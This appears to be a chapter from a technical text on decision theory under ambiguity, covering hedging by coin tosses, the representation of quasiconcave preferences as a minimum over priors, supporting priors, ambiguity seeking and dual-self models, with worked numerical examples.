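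The maxmin rule shows which step of Raiffa's argument a person who values hedging can reject. If the set of priors contains every prior that gives red probability one third, the chosen bets are worth 33.3 and 66.7, and the rejected bets are worth 0 and 33.3. Each coin toss is worth 50 if treated as a mixture. This equals the average value of the chosen bets, but the rejected bets average only 16.7, and hedging adds the other 33.3. Raiffa's step from preferring the bets to preferring the toss between them requires independence for ambiguous acts, which is the assumption in dispute.

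A coin toss poses a harder problem for people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. They could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which would give them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. If this is as good as betting on the known urn, they should not pay to avoid the unknown one. Defenders of Schmeidler's axiom often describe mixing this way. Karni and colleagues, for instance, explain it as tossing a fair coin to choose between two bets of unknown odds.

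The argument depends on treating a toss between bets as a mixture of them within each state. In *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) identify the assumption that permits this, which they call consequentialism. It requires a person to be indifferent between two courses of action that give the same distribution of consequences in every state. Tossing a coin to choose a colour gives an even chance of the prize whether the ball is red or black, so a consequentialist values the toss at 50.

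Someone who thinks of the coin as landing first may see no gain from the toss. After heads they hold a bet on red, worth 40, and after tails a bet on black, also worth 40, so the average is 40. As in Monet and Vergopoulos's example of the coin and the urn, the two values differ only because of the order of the calculation. The person may also want to toss again, because once they see the coin land heads, they hold an ordinary bet on red and have as much reason to toss as they had the first time. To keep the hedge, they would have to commit themselves in advance, or ask someone to draw the ball before tossing the coin.

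In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, Schmeidler's axiom concerns only coins tossed after the state is determined. A person can accept the axiom and still consider a coin tossed in advance useless, provided they reject consequentialism for such tosses. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use coins to hedge.

Brewer gave a different reply in 1963, arguing that Raiffa's comparison applies only to people who can choose which side to bet on. Someone offered only a bet on red cannot use the coin to hedge, whenever it is tossed. Most ambiguous prospects outside the laboratory are like this. A homeowner who does not know how likely a flood is cannot toss a coin to decide whether to lose money if there is a flood or if there isn't one.

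### When randomising makes a prospect worse

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that people averse to ambiguity may dislike having a coin tossed in advance to choose between bets. In their example, a person unfamiliar with both Athens and Beijing considers two bets. One pays $100 if the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, and the other pays the same if the temperature in Beijing is at least 20°C. A coin toss between the bets still leaves the person with an ambiguous bet, and it makes two unfamiliar temperatures relevant instead of one.

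In Akita and Nakamura's model, the person can narrow their set of priors at a cost. They may do so by thinking harder about which priors are reasonable, or by adopting a more optimistic view. They choose the set M before the coin lands, and evaluate a lottery P over acts by

U(P) = max { Σ P(f) × min Eₚ[u(f)] − c(M) }, over all available sets M

where the sum covers the acts f in the lottery, the minimum is over priors p in M, and a narrower set never costs less than a wider one that contains it.

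Suppose the person starts with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for each city, and can narrow either range to between 0.4 and 0.6 at a cost of 4. If they hold only the bet on Athens, narrowing that range gives 40 − 4 = 36, compared with 30 if they leave it alone. The bet on Beijing is worth 36 for the same reason. With a coin toss between the two bets, narrowing both ranges gives 40 − 8 = 32, narrowing one gives 35 − 4 = 31, and narrowing neither gives 30. The toss is therefore worth 32, which is less than either bet alone.

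The same numbers give a different result for the unknown urn. Narrowing the range for red also narrows the range for black, so tossing a coin in advance to choose between the bets is worth 40 − 4 = 36, the same as either bet. If the coin is instead settled within each state, the prospect is worth 50 and the person doesn't need to narrow either range.

One of the model's axioms requires that mixing within each state be at least as good as tossing first. This is weaker than Schmeidler's axiom, which can fail in the model. Mixing the Athens and Beijing bets within each state gives 100 if both cities are warm, 50 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. If the person's priors allow both events to have their lowest probabilities at once, this mixture is also worth only 32, although each bet alone is worth 36. The mixture depends on more unknowns than either bet does, as with green and blue in the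 120-ball urn, and quasiconcavity is hardest to defend for mixtures of this kind.

People who rank acts identically can still differ in their attitudes to coin tosses. Akita and Nakamura construct a person who ranks acts exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, but departs from expected utility when choosing among lotteries over acts.

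## Finding the beliefs behind a quasiconcave functional

Maxmin and variational rules are both quasiconcave, and both take a minimum over priors. The two facts are connected. In *Uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that every normalised, monotone, continuous and quasiconcave I has the form

I(a) = min G(Eₚ[a], p), over all priors p

for a suitable function G of a number t and a prior p. This holds even for functionals whose formulas contain no priors, such as the square root of the product of two payoffs. One can construct G from I itself:

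G(t, p) = the highest value I(b) among profiles b with Eₚ[b] ≤ t

(If there is no highest value, G is the least upper bound, which may be infinite.) We can read p(s) as the price of one unit of payoff in state s. The expected payoff of a profile is then its cost, t is a budget, and G(t, p) is the most that the person could achieve with that budget. In consumer theory, G is called indirect utility. The formula sets a budget just large enough to buy a, and minimises over prices what the person would gain from being free to buy something else.

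The mathematics goes back to a 1949 paper by de Finetti and to Werner Fenchel's work in the early 1950s on functions with convex level sets.

### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many states and K is an open interval. The person can afford a itself whatever the prices, so G(Eₚ[a], p) ≥ I(a) for every prior p, which is one half of the proof.

We still need to find one prior for which the two are equal. Let B be the set of profiles better than a. If B is empty, any prior works. Otherwise, B is convex because I is quasiconcave, and open because I is continuous. Let B⁺ be the set of all lists of numbers that are at least as high in every state as some member of B, including lists that go above K. B⁺ contains B and is still convex and open. It does not contain a, because if a were at least as high in every state as some b in B, monotonicity would imply I(a) ≥ I(b) > I(a).

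A point outside an open convex set can be separated from it. With two states, this means that one can draw a straight line through a that leaves all of B⁺ on one side. In general, there are weights w(s), not all zero, such that

Σ w(s)b(s) > Σ w(s)a(s), for every b in B⁺

None of these weights can be negative, because B⁺ contains profiles with an arbitrarily high payoff in any given state, and a negative weight on that state would make the left-hand side smaller than the right. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives a prior p, under which every profile better than a has a higher expected payoff than a. So no profile with an expected payoff of at most Eₚ[a] under p is better than a, which means that G(Eₚ[a], p) = I(a).

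The argument also works with infinitely many states, although the prior may then be only finitely additive.

### What each property contributes

Monotonicity of I is what makes the weights a prior. Without it, some weights can be negative, like the −2 in the mean-variance example.

Normalisation fixes the lowest value of G. A sure t has an expected payoff of t under every prior, so the formula gives it the value min G(t, p), and normalisation requires

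min G(t, p) = t, over all priors p

G(t, p) is never below t, because the person can always choose a sure t. For each t, G(t, p) equals t for at least one prior p.

Continuity of I makes G lower semicontinuous, meaning that G at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Lower semicontinuity guarantees that some prior attains the minimum. It isn't enough to make the I given by the formula continuous, so Cerreia-Vioglio (2011) adds a separate continuity condition on G when restating the theorem in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*.

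Quasiconcavity is needed for the minimum to return I at all. Take the maxmax rule with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 and payoffs from 0 to 100. At even prices, the cost of a sure 50 is also enough to buy the bet on red, which this rule values at 60. At any other prices the person can do at least as well, so the formula gives a sure 50 the value 60. (Without quasiconcavity, one needs a maximum over several functions G as well as the minimum over priors.)

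Conversely, if G(t, p) is increasing in t, then the minimum of G(Eₚ[a], p) over priors p is monotone and quasiconcave in a. It is monotone because raising a payoff cannot lower Eₚ[a], and so cannot lower G(Eₚ[a], p), for any p. It is quasiconcave because, for each p, the expected payoff of a mixture of two profiles lies between their expected payoffs, so G for the mixture is at least the smaller of G's values for the two profiles. This remains true after taking the minimum over p.

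G is also quasiconvex in t and p together: if it is at most v at two pairs (t, p), it is at most v at any average of them. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) attributes both this property and the minimum to the taste for mixtures, but G as defined above is quasiconvex whatever I is, so only the minimum depends on that taste. G is at most v exactly when every profile with I above v has an expected value above t under p. These inequalities are linear in t and p, so any average of two solutions is also a solution.

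### G for the usual rules

For maxmin, let K be the whole real line and let C be the set of priors that give red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If p is in C, any profile with an expected payoff of at most t under p has a lowest expected payoff over C of at most t. A sure payoff of t reaches this bound, so G(t, p) = t.

Now let p give red a probability of 0.3, which is outside C. The profile (t + 7z, t − 3z) has expected value t under p for every z, since 0.3 × 7z = 0.7 × 3z. But for positive z its lowest expected value over C is t + z, at a probability of 0.4. Since z can be arbitrarily large, G(t, p) is infinite. G is also infinite for every other prior outside C, so the formula reduces to the lowest expected value over C.

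The variational rule gives

G(t, p) = t + c(p)

This follows from translation invariance when K is the whole real line. Adding t to every payoff of a profile raises both its cost and its value by t, so G(t, p) = t + G(0, p). The cost function is c(p) = G(0, p), so the penalty on a prior p is the most the person could gain by trading at prices p with a budget of zero.

Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro proposed confidence preferences in 2009, for payoffs that are never below 0. The person has a degree of confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1 in each prior, with full confidence in at least one, and ignores priors whose confidence is below a threshold β:

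I(a) = min Eₚ[a]/φ(p), over all p with φ(p) ≥ β

Here the formula works with G(t, p) = t/φ(p) for priors that meet the threshold and an infinite G for the others. Suppose that confidence in a probability r of red is 1 − |r − 0.5| and the threshold is 0.9. The remaining priors still run from 0.4 to 0.6, but the bet on red is now worth 40/0.9, or about 44.4, instead of the 40 it is worth under maxmin, because the person has less than full confidence in the prior of 0.4.

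Researchers in finance use the same duality for risk measures, which are quasiconvex rather than quasiconcave because a higher number means more risk. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) extends the duality to cases where the payoffs themselves are uncertain and applies the result to a certainty equivalent.

### A worked example

Let payoffs be positive, and let

I(x, y) = √(xy)

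The functional √(xy) is normalised, since √(k × k) = k, and it is monotone and continuous. It is quasiconcave because the profiles worth at least v lie on or above the curve xy = v², and that region contains every mixture of its members.

Let p be the probability of the first state. To find G(t, p), we maximise √(xy) subject to px + (1 − p)y ≤ t. The two terms on the left are the amounts spent on each state. Their product is at most (t/2)², which the person reaches by spending half the budget on each, so

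p(1 − p)xy ≤ t²/4

and therefore

G(t, p) = t / (2√(p(1 − p)))

If p is 0 or 1, one of the states has probability zero, so its payoff can grow without limit without changing the expected payoff, and G is infinite. The formula for G is the one for confidence preferences with φ(p) = 2√(p(1 − p)), except that it has no threshold.

The profile (4, 1) has a value of 2. Its expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which gives these results:

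| Probability of the first state | Expected payoff of (4, 1) | Best affordable profile | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | (6.5, 0.72) | 2.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | (4, 1) | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | (3.17, 1.36) | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | (2.13, 8.5) | 4.25 |

The minimum is 2, the correct value, and it occurs at p = 0.2. At prices 0.2 and 0.8, the profile (4, 1) already divides the budget equally, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1, so the person gains nothing by trading. For any profile (x, y), the minimising prior satisfies px = (1 − p)y, so p = y/(x + y).

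### What the minimising prior means

A prior p supports the choice of a if no profile with the same or a lower expected payoff under p is better than a. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *On the equality of Clarke-Rockafellar and Greenberg-Pierskalla differentials*, prove that when K is open, the minimising priors are exactly the supporting ones. This is nearly a restatement of the definition, since G(Eₚ[a], p) = I(a) means that no profile with an expected payoff of at most Eₚ[a] under p is better than a.

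In the example, (5, 0.75) and (3, 1.25) also have an expected payoff of 1.6 when p is 0.2. Both are worth only about 1.94, so someone who holds (4, 1) would refuse to bet at these odds in either direction. Where I is differentiable and its partial derivatives are not all zero, dividing them by their sum gives the prior. At (4, 1) they are 0.25 and 1, so the prior is (0.2, 0.8).

A profile can also have several supporting priors. Under maxmin with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, every prior in that range supports a sure 50. If K is the whole real line, only 0.4 supports (100, 0).

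Support is a weaker relation when adding the same positive amount in every state does not always increase I. For example, the rule with the thick region of indifference assigns (−5, 10) the value 0, and a probability of 0.7 for the first state supports that act. But (−5.1, 10) also has the value 0, even though it has a lower expected value under that probability.

√(xy) treats the two states alike, so we should not read 0.2 as the person's probability for the first state. The supporting prior gives that state probability 0.8 at (1, 4) and 0.5 at any sure payoff. If these numbers were opinions about the state, the person would change their mind whenever someone swapped the payoffs. The same choices fit a person who always considers the states equally likely and maximises the average logarithm of the payoffs.

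The smooth rule shows even more clearly that supporting priors can differ from a person's opinions. With the square root and equal weight on the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for red, the prior that supports (90, 10) gives red a probability of about 0.49. This is a weighted average of the two candidate priors, with more weight on 0.4 because an extra unit of expected payoff matters more under the prior where the profile does worse. It therefore differs from both candidate priors and from their equal-weighted average, 0.5.

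Supporting priors help predict trade. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, define subjective beliefs for convex preferences and characterise them by market behaviour. They show that when the total amount available is the same in every state, full insurance is efficient if and only if the traders share at least one belief.

Suppose two people have linear utility for money and start with sure amounts. Both follow maxmin, the first with probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second with probabilities from 0.65 to 0.8. The first agrees to pay the second $10 if the ball is red and receive $17 if it is black. In the worst case, this bet is worth 0.4 × 17 − 0.6 × 10 = $0.80 to the first person and 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 17 = $0.55 to the second. Both gain, so full insurance was not efficient. If the second person's range began at 0.55, the ranges would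 overlap and no bet could benefit both. This prediction requires only that the priors describe which trades people accept.

An alternative is to look for one set of priors for the whole preference instead of a separate prior for each profile. In *Rational preferences under ambiguity*, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call f unambiguously preferred to g if mixing both acts with any third act, in the same proportions, leaves f at least as good as g. Every MBA preference has a unique closed and convex set of "relevant priors" such that f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in the set. For quasiconcave functionals, this set is the smallest closed and convex set that contains the supporting priors of all profiles, at least when K is the whole real line.

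The square-root rule shows how large this set can be. The person prefers (4, 1), worth 2, to a sure 1.9. After an equal mixture with (100, 1), the profiles become (52, 1) and (50.95, 1.45), worth about 7.2 and 8.6, so the ranking reverses. Since y/(x + y) can be any number between 0 and 1, every ranking not due to dominance is contradicted by some supporting prior. By this standard the person regards every prior as relevant, even though their choices also fit a constant belief in even odds. The two descriptions fit the same behaviour but differ in how much of it they attribute to the person's beliefs and how much to their attitude to ambiguity.

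Cerreia-Vioglio interprets G as a ranking of priors by plausibility. On this account, the person first chooses a set of relevant priors and then treats some of them as more plausible than others. Under maxmin, all the priors in C are equally plausible. In the square-root example, the most plausible prior would be 0.5, where G(t, p) is lowest for a given t. The prior that supports (4, 1) is still 0.2, because a less plausible prior can give the minimum if the profile does badly enough under it.

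In *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, Hill (2021) argues for separating how imprecise a person's evaluation is from how much they dislike imprecision. For the two-colour urn, α-maxmin with α = 0.75 and priors from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the same values as maxmin with priors from 0.45 to 0.55. The dual representation yields the narrower range in both cases, so it cannot show whether the person has precise beliefs and a strong dislike of imprecision, or imprecise beliefs and a weak dislike of it.

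Hill's solution is to compare the bet with bets on urns whose composition the person knows only as a range. Suppose the person knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least n red and at least n black balls. For the α-maxmin person, a bet on red from this urn is worth 0.75n + 0.25(100 − n), which equals the original bet's value of 45 when n is 40. For the maxmin person, it is worth n, which equals 45 when n is 45. The comparison therefore distinguishes two people who rank all the ordinary bets on the unknown urn identically. It assumes that people feel the same way about a range they are told as about imprecision in their own judgement.

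### When the payoff range has limits

The proof assumed that K is open. If K includes an endpoint, there may be no minimising prior. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 100, and a person ranks profiles (x, y), which give x in the first state and y in the second, by y + √x. This ranking is monotone, continuous and quasiconcave, and we can convert it to a certainty equivalent in the usual way. The profile (0, 1) scores 1, but under every prior, some profile with no higher expected payoff scores more. If the second state has positive probability, trading a little y for x at the same expected payoff raises the score, because √x is infinitely steep at 0. As the probability of the first state approaches 1, the highest score among profiles with no higher expected payoff than (0, 1) approaches 1, but when that probability equals 1, the highest score jumps to 100. The formula then holds only with a greatest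 lower bound in place of the minimum.

A limited payoff range also means that G is no longer unique. Suppose that some other function H, increasing in t, represents the same I as a minimum over priors. Any profile b that costs at most t then satisfies

I(b) ≤ H(Eₚ[b], p) ≤ H(t, p)

so G(t, p) is at most H(t, p). The definition therefore gives the lowest function that works. Cerreia-Vioglio reports that when K is the whole real line, and once u is fixed, only one function with the required convexity and continuity properties works.

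With payoffs from 0 to 100, the maxmin person cannot increase z without limit at prices of 0.3 for red and 0.7 for black. With a budget of 50, their best profile is about (100, 28.6), which is worth 57.1. So G(50, p) is 57.1 for this prior, but replacing it with infinity would not change the value of any profile.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, study this problem for the cost function c. They show that when K is bounded, each variational preference has a lowest and a highest cost function, and every convex and lower semicontinuous function between them represents the same preference. If K is unbounded, the two are the same. The lowest cost of a prior is the largest amount by which any profile's value exceeds its expected payoff under that prior, so it cannot be more than the length of K. For the maxmin person and a probability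 of 0.3, the lowest cost is 10, because the bet on red is worth 40 and has an expected payoff of 30, and the highest cost is infinite.

In their interpretation, the lowest cost function represents the person's attitude to uncertainty, and the highest represents the uncertainty the person perceives. The relevant priors are exactly those with a finite highest cost, together with their limits. For maxmin, these are the priors in C, but the lowest cost function is finite for every prior and so does not identify this set.

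Payoffs at the ends of the range also make supporting priors less informative. If K runs from 0 to 100, every probability of red from 0 to 0.4 supports the bet on red, (100, 0). At a probability of 0.3, the bet's expected payoff is 30, and no available profile with an expected payoff of 30 or less is worth more than 40. If payoffs could be any real number, the person could do better at that probability by raising the payoff for red above 100 and lowering the payoff for black below 0. The profile (90, 10) leaves room for such trades within the range, so only 0.4 supports it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore recover the relevant priors from acts whose payoffs all lie strictly inside the range. An interviewer who offers bets only between the best and worst available prizes may be unable to distinguish a person with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 at a given bet from one who is certain of a much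 lower probability and applies a penalty for relying on it.

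## Recognising ambiguity seeking, neutrality and mixed attitudes

Ellsberg's minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours. If they treat the colours alike, the bets on red and on black are equally good to them, and the even mixture of the two, which is the same as a bet on the known urn, is worse than either. They therefore violate quasiconcavity. Their choices fit quasiconvexity, the reverse inequality:

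I(αa + (1 − α)b) ≤ the larger of I(a) and I(b)

Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, states the matching condition on preferences as an axiom of uncertainty seeking: if f ∼ g, then f ≿ αf + (1 − α)g for every α in (0, 1). When I is continuous, this axiom is equivalent to the inequality, by the argument for Schmeidler's axiom with the inequalities reversed. The maxmax rule satisfies both. For example, with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, it values the bets on red and on black at 60 each and their mixture at 50.

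### Turning aversion into seeking

Most results about aversion carry over to seeking by a change of sign. Given a functional I, define its conjugate, which Fabbri and colleagues use in their proofs:

J(a) = −I(−a)

- J is normalised if I is, because J(k) = −I(−k) = k.
- J is monotone if I is. When a is at least as high as b in every state, −a is at most as high as −b, so I(−a) ≤ I(−b) and J(a) ≥ J(b).
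- J is quasiconvex if I is quasiconcave. A mixture of −a and −b is worth at least the smaller of I(−a) and I(−b). Changing the signs, the same mixture of a and b is worth at most the larger of J(a) and J(b) under J.

Taking the conjugate twice gives back I. For maxmin, J(a) = −min Eₚ[−a] = max Eₚ[a], which is maxmax with the same priors. The variational rule becomes the maximum of Eₚ[a] − c(p), which subtracts the penalty c(p) instead of adding it. A Choquet rule stays a Choquet rule, but each event A gets the weight 1 − v(not A). If red and black each had a weight of 0.4, each now has 0.6.

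The conjugate applies to payoffs in −K, which may not overlap with K. When K runs from 0 to 100, we can instead use J(a) = 100 − I(100 − a), which has the same three properties. The profile 100 − a pays most where a pays least. If a is the bet on red, 100 − a is the bet on black, so J(100, 0) = 100 − I(0, 100) = 100 − 40 = 60.

If losses are possible, J also gives the value one person puts on each side of a bet. A maxmin person who values owning the bet on red at 40 finds having to pay out on it as bad as a sure loss of 60, because the worst prior for someone who owes the prize gives red a probability of 0.6. A maxmax person would value owning the bet at 60 and find having to pay out on it only as bad as a sure loss of 40.

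The same change of sign gives the beliefs behind an ambiguity-seeking functional. Applying the duality theorem for quasiconcave functionals to J shows that, when I is quasiconvex, I(a) is the maximum over priors p of H(Eₚ[a], p), where H(t, p) is the lowest value of I(b) among profiles b whose expected payoff under p is at least t.

### Neutral towards hedging, but not expected utility

Someone who satisfies both inequalities is indifferent between an act and any mixture of it with an equally good act, so hedging never helps or hurts them. This does not by itself show that they maximise expected utility.

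This is correct if I is translation invariant and K is the whole real line. Quasiconcavity then implies concavity, and quasiconvexity implies convexity by the same argument. A functional that is both concave and convex is linear apart from a constant, and if it is also normalised and monotone, it is an expected value. Xia reaches the same conclusion from weak certainty independence. Under this axiom, if two acts are each mixed with the same sure payoff, replacing that payoff with another sure payoff does not change their ranking.

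Without translation invariance, the conclusion can fail when K is bounded. Let payoffs run from 0 to 1, with two states, and let

I(x, y) = (0.4x + 0.6y) / (1 − 0.2(x − y))

The denominator lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is always positive. For a sure payoff k, the value is k/1 = k, so I is normalised. To find the profiles worth v, set the formula equal to v and rearrange:

(0.4 + 0.2v)x + (0.6 − 0.2v)y = v

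This is the equation of a straight line. The profiles worth more than v lie on one side and those worth less on the other, so I is both quasiconcave and quasiconvex. I is also strictly monotone, because its partial derivatives are 0.4 + 0.2v and 0.6 − 0.2v, each divided by the denominator, and all three quantities are positive.

The coefficients of x and y add up to one, so at each level v the person behaves as if the first state had a probability of 0.4 + 0.2v. The profile (1, 0) is worth 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the implied probability at that level is also 0.5. The profile (0.5, 0) is worth 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, because the implied probability at this lower level is only about 0.444. It would be worth 0.25 if the probability stayed at 0.5.

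In terms of choices, this person is indifferent between (1, 0) and a sure 0.5. After an equal mixture of each with a sure 0, they strictly prefer the sure 0.25 to (0.5, 0). An expected utility maximiser would still be indifferent. The person has no taste or distaste for hedging between equally good acts, but the implied belief changes with how well off they are. (No single prior gives every profile an expected payoff at least as high as its value here, so this functional has an empty core.)

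Ozbek obtains functionals of this type, with one prior for each level, from a condition called mixture-betweenness. It requires a mixture of two acts to rank strictly between them when one is better, and to be as good as both when they are equally good. Adding translation invariance makes the prior the same at every level, which gives expected utility.

An unbounded payoff range has the same effect. In the example, the lines for different values of v have different slopes, so they must cross. They all cross at (3, −2), where the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero. The formula therefore works on any payoff range strictly between −2 and 3, but not on the whole real line.

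The general argument does not depend on this formula. Suppose that a continuous I satisfies both inequalities and that K is the whole real line. The profiles worth more than v form a convex set, and so do those worth less than v. Some prior therefore separates the two sets, so that under this prior every profile worth more than v has an expected payoff of at least v, and every profile worth less has one of at most v.

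If the priors for two levels v and w were different, with w higher than v, some profile would have an expected payoff below v under the prior for v and above w under the prior for w. That profile would have to be worth at most v and at least w, which is impossible. In the example, the priors for levels 0.25 and 0.5 give the first state probabilities of 0.45 and 0.5, and the profile (4, −2.9) has expected payoffs of 0.205 and 0.55 under them. The prior must therefore be the same at every level, and I is the expected payoff under that prior.

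### People who like some hedges and dislike others

Many functionals satisfy neither inequality. One example is the α-maxmin rule with three states, α = 0.75 and every prior possible. The value of a profile is then 0.75 times its lowest payoff plus 0.25 times its highest.

| Profiles mixed equally | Value of each | Mixture | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) | 25 | (50, 50, 0) | 12.5 |
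| (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100) | 25 | (50, 50, 50) | 50 |

The first row violates quasiconcavity, as the same rule did with α = 0.99. The second row violates quasiconvexity, because mixing a bet on one state with a bet against it raises the worst payoff to 50. An equal mix of bets on all three states gives a sure 33.3, so this person dislikes combining two of the bets but likes combining all three.

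With more states, even a complete hedge can be unattractive. In *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) discuss an urn with up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Under the rule above, a bet that pays 100 is worth 25 whether it is on any one colour or any five. If the urn were known to contain the ten colours in equal numbers, these bets would be worth 10 and 50. The person therefore prefers the unknown urn when betting on one colour and the known urn when betting on five, a pattern that Ellsberg conjectured and later experiments found.

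Chandrasekher and colleagues describe such people by counting the acts that a hedge combines. A person is k-ambiguity averse if a mixture of k equally good acts is at least as good as the acts themselves whenever it removes all the ambiguity. They show that with at least k states, the α-maxmin rule has this property for every set of priors exactly when α ≥ 1 − 1/k. With α = 0.75, the property holds for up to four acts.

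The case where k events partition the states and every prior is possible shows why α cannot be lower. A bet of 100 on any one event is worth 100(1 − α), and an equal mixture of all k bets pays 100/k for certain. The mixture is at least as good as a single bet only if α ≥ 1 − 1/k.

To see that this is enough, take the most favourable prior for each of the k acts and let q be the average of these k priors. Each act's expected value under q is at least 1/k times its highest expected value plus (1 − 1/k) times its lowest. If 1 − α ≤ 1/k, this is at least the act's α-maxmin value. Any mixture of the acts therefore has an expected value under q of at least their common α-maxmin value. If the mixture is sure, its payoff equals its expected value, so the payoff is also at least this value.

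### A hopeful self and a cautious self

Fabbri and colleagues prove that every normalised, monotone and continuous I, including one that represents mixed attitudes, is a maximum of monotone, quasiconcave functions. This holds whatever the number of states and whether or not K is bounded.

To construct these functions, choose any profile b. For a profile a, add the same amount k to every payoff of b, making k as large as possible while b + k is no higher than a in any state and stays within the payoff range. Let S_b(a) be I(b + k) for this k. (More precisely, S_b(a) is the least upper bound of I(b + k) over all k that fit, and it is minus infinity if none does.)

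- S_b is monotone, because a higher a leaves room for a larger k.
- S_b is quasiconcave, because if b + k fits below two profiles, it fits below every mixture of them.
- S_b(a) is never above I(a), because I is monotone. When b is a itself, k is 0 and the two are equal.

So I(a) is the highest value of S_b(a) over all b. This does not make I quasiconcave, because a maximum of quasiconcave functions need not be quasiconcave. For example, maxmax is a maximum of expected values, each of which is quasiconcave, but maxmax is generally not quasiconcave.

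If I is translation invariant and K is the whole real line, the functions have a familiar form. The largest k that fits is the smallest difference between a(s) and b(s) in any state, which is also the lowest expected difference under any prior. Therefore

I(a) = max over b of min over p of { Eₚ[a] + c_b(p) }, where c_b(p) = I(b) − Eₚ[b]

For each b, the inner minimum is a variational rule, except that its costs can be negative. Chandrasekher et al. and Xia both derive this form and interpret it as a game between two selves. The hopeful self first chooses a cost function, and the cautious self then chooses the prior that gives the lowest total. If I is also positively homogeneous, the hopeful self instead chooses a set of priors from a given collection, and the cautious self picks the worst prior in that set. For preferences that are not translation invariant, the hopeful self chooses one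 of the functions G(t, p) that represent quasiconcave functionals.

In the α-maxmin example, the hopeful self chooses a prior q, the cautious self then chooses any prior p, and the bet is evaluated with 0.75p + 0.25q. For (100, 0, 0), the hopeful self puts all of q's weight on the first state and the cautious self gives that state no weight in p, so its probability is 0.25 and the bet is worth 25. For (50, 50, 0), the cautious self puts all of p's weight on the third state, and the hopeful self can add only a 25 per cent chance of 50, so the bet is worth 12.5.

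This way of writing the rule also explains why this person accepts hedges of four bets but may not accept hedges of five. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that a person is k-ambiguity averse exactly when any k of the sets available to the hopeful self have a prior in common. If q gives one state probability one, the set contains every prior that gives that state a probability of at least 0.25. Four such sets for different states can share a prior, but five cannot, because the probabilities would add up to more than one.

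Chandrasekher and colleagues use the game to describe attitudes that differ between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, which α-maxmin cannot do. If the probability of an event ranges from p₁ to p₂, the α-maxmin values of a bet of 100 on the event and a bet of 100 against it add up to

100 − 100(2α − 1)(p₂ − p₁)

For every ambiguous event, the total is below 100 when α is above one half and above 100 when α is below one half. But some investors seem to dislike ambiguity about foreign shares and like it about domestic ones.

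Suppose the two selves have different sets of priors. The cautious self is sure that the domestic market is equally likely to rise or fall, but considers any probability possible for the foreign market. The hopeful self is sure that the foreign market is equally likely to rise or fall, but considers any probability possible for the domestic market. With a weight of 0.75 on the cautious self, a bet on the domestic market rising and a bet on it falling are each worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5. The corresponding foreign bets are each worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 50 = 12.5.

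The two selves are an interpretation of the formula, and choices between acts cannot confirm it. The construction with S_b works for any monotone functional, including expected utility. Applying it to J shows that I is also a minimum of monotone, quasiconvex functions, so the same choices fit a game in which the cautious self moves first. Fabbri and colleagues mention a different reading, based on Jacques Drèze's work, with only one self. The maximum represents an action the person takes to make good outcomes more likely, and the minimum represents their worry that the action will not affect the odds as expected.

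*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* ranks one act above another only when the selves agree, so some acts are incomparable. When the selves share a set of priors, any complete extension of this ranking that satisfies the maxmin axioms other than uncertainty aversion is α-maxmin with a unique α. If someone could say only that the bet on red was worth between 40 and 60, α determines which value in that range the bet receives.

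### Combining a functional with its conjugate

Hill proposes a more economical way to allow for mixed attitudes. Start with any quasiconcave functional I and add one parameter:

I_α(a) = αI(a) + (1 − α)J(a)

The mixture αI + (1 − α)J equals the original functional I when α = 1 and its ambiguity-seeking conjugate J when α = 0. If I is maxmin, the mixture is α-maxmin. If I is the variational rule with the entropy penalty and λ = 100, the bet on red is worth 38.0 under I and 62.0 under J, so it is worth 44.0 under the mixture with α = 0.75.

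Setting α to one half does not produce neutrality. I_α is then its own conjugate, so owning a bet and owing it have values of equal size, and bets of 100 on and against any event are worth 100 in total. But with three states and every prior possible, (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) are worth 50 each, while their even mixture is worth 25. A test that compares only bets on and against an event can therefore mistake a person with strong preferences about hedging for an expected utility maximiser. Under the functional I with straight indifference lines, hedging between equally good acts never matters, but I is not its own conjugate. I(0.5, 0) is 0.222, while the conjugate on the range from 0 to 1 gives 1 − I(0.5, 1), or about 0.273, for the same act.

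Hill's main axiom restricts how attitudes can vary. If someone prefers a known even chance of a prize both to a bet on an event and to a bet against it, they cannot also prefer a bet on a completely unknown urn to both of those bets. The first preference suggests that they dislike imprecision, and the second would suggest that they like it. A single α is too restrictive for someone whose attitude depends on the subject, such as the investor who likes ambiguity only about domestic shares.

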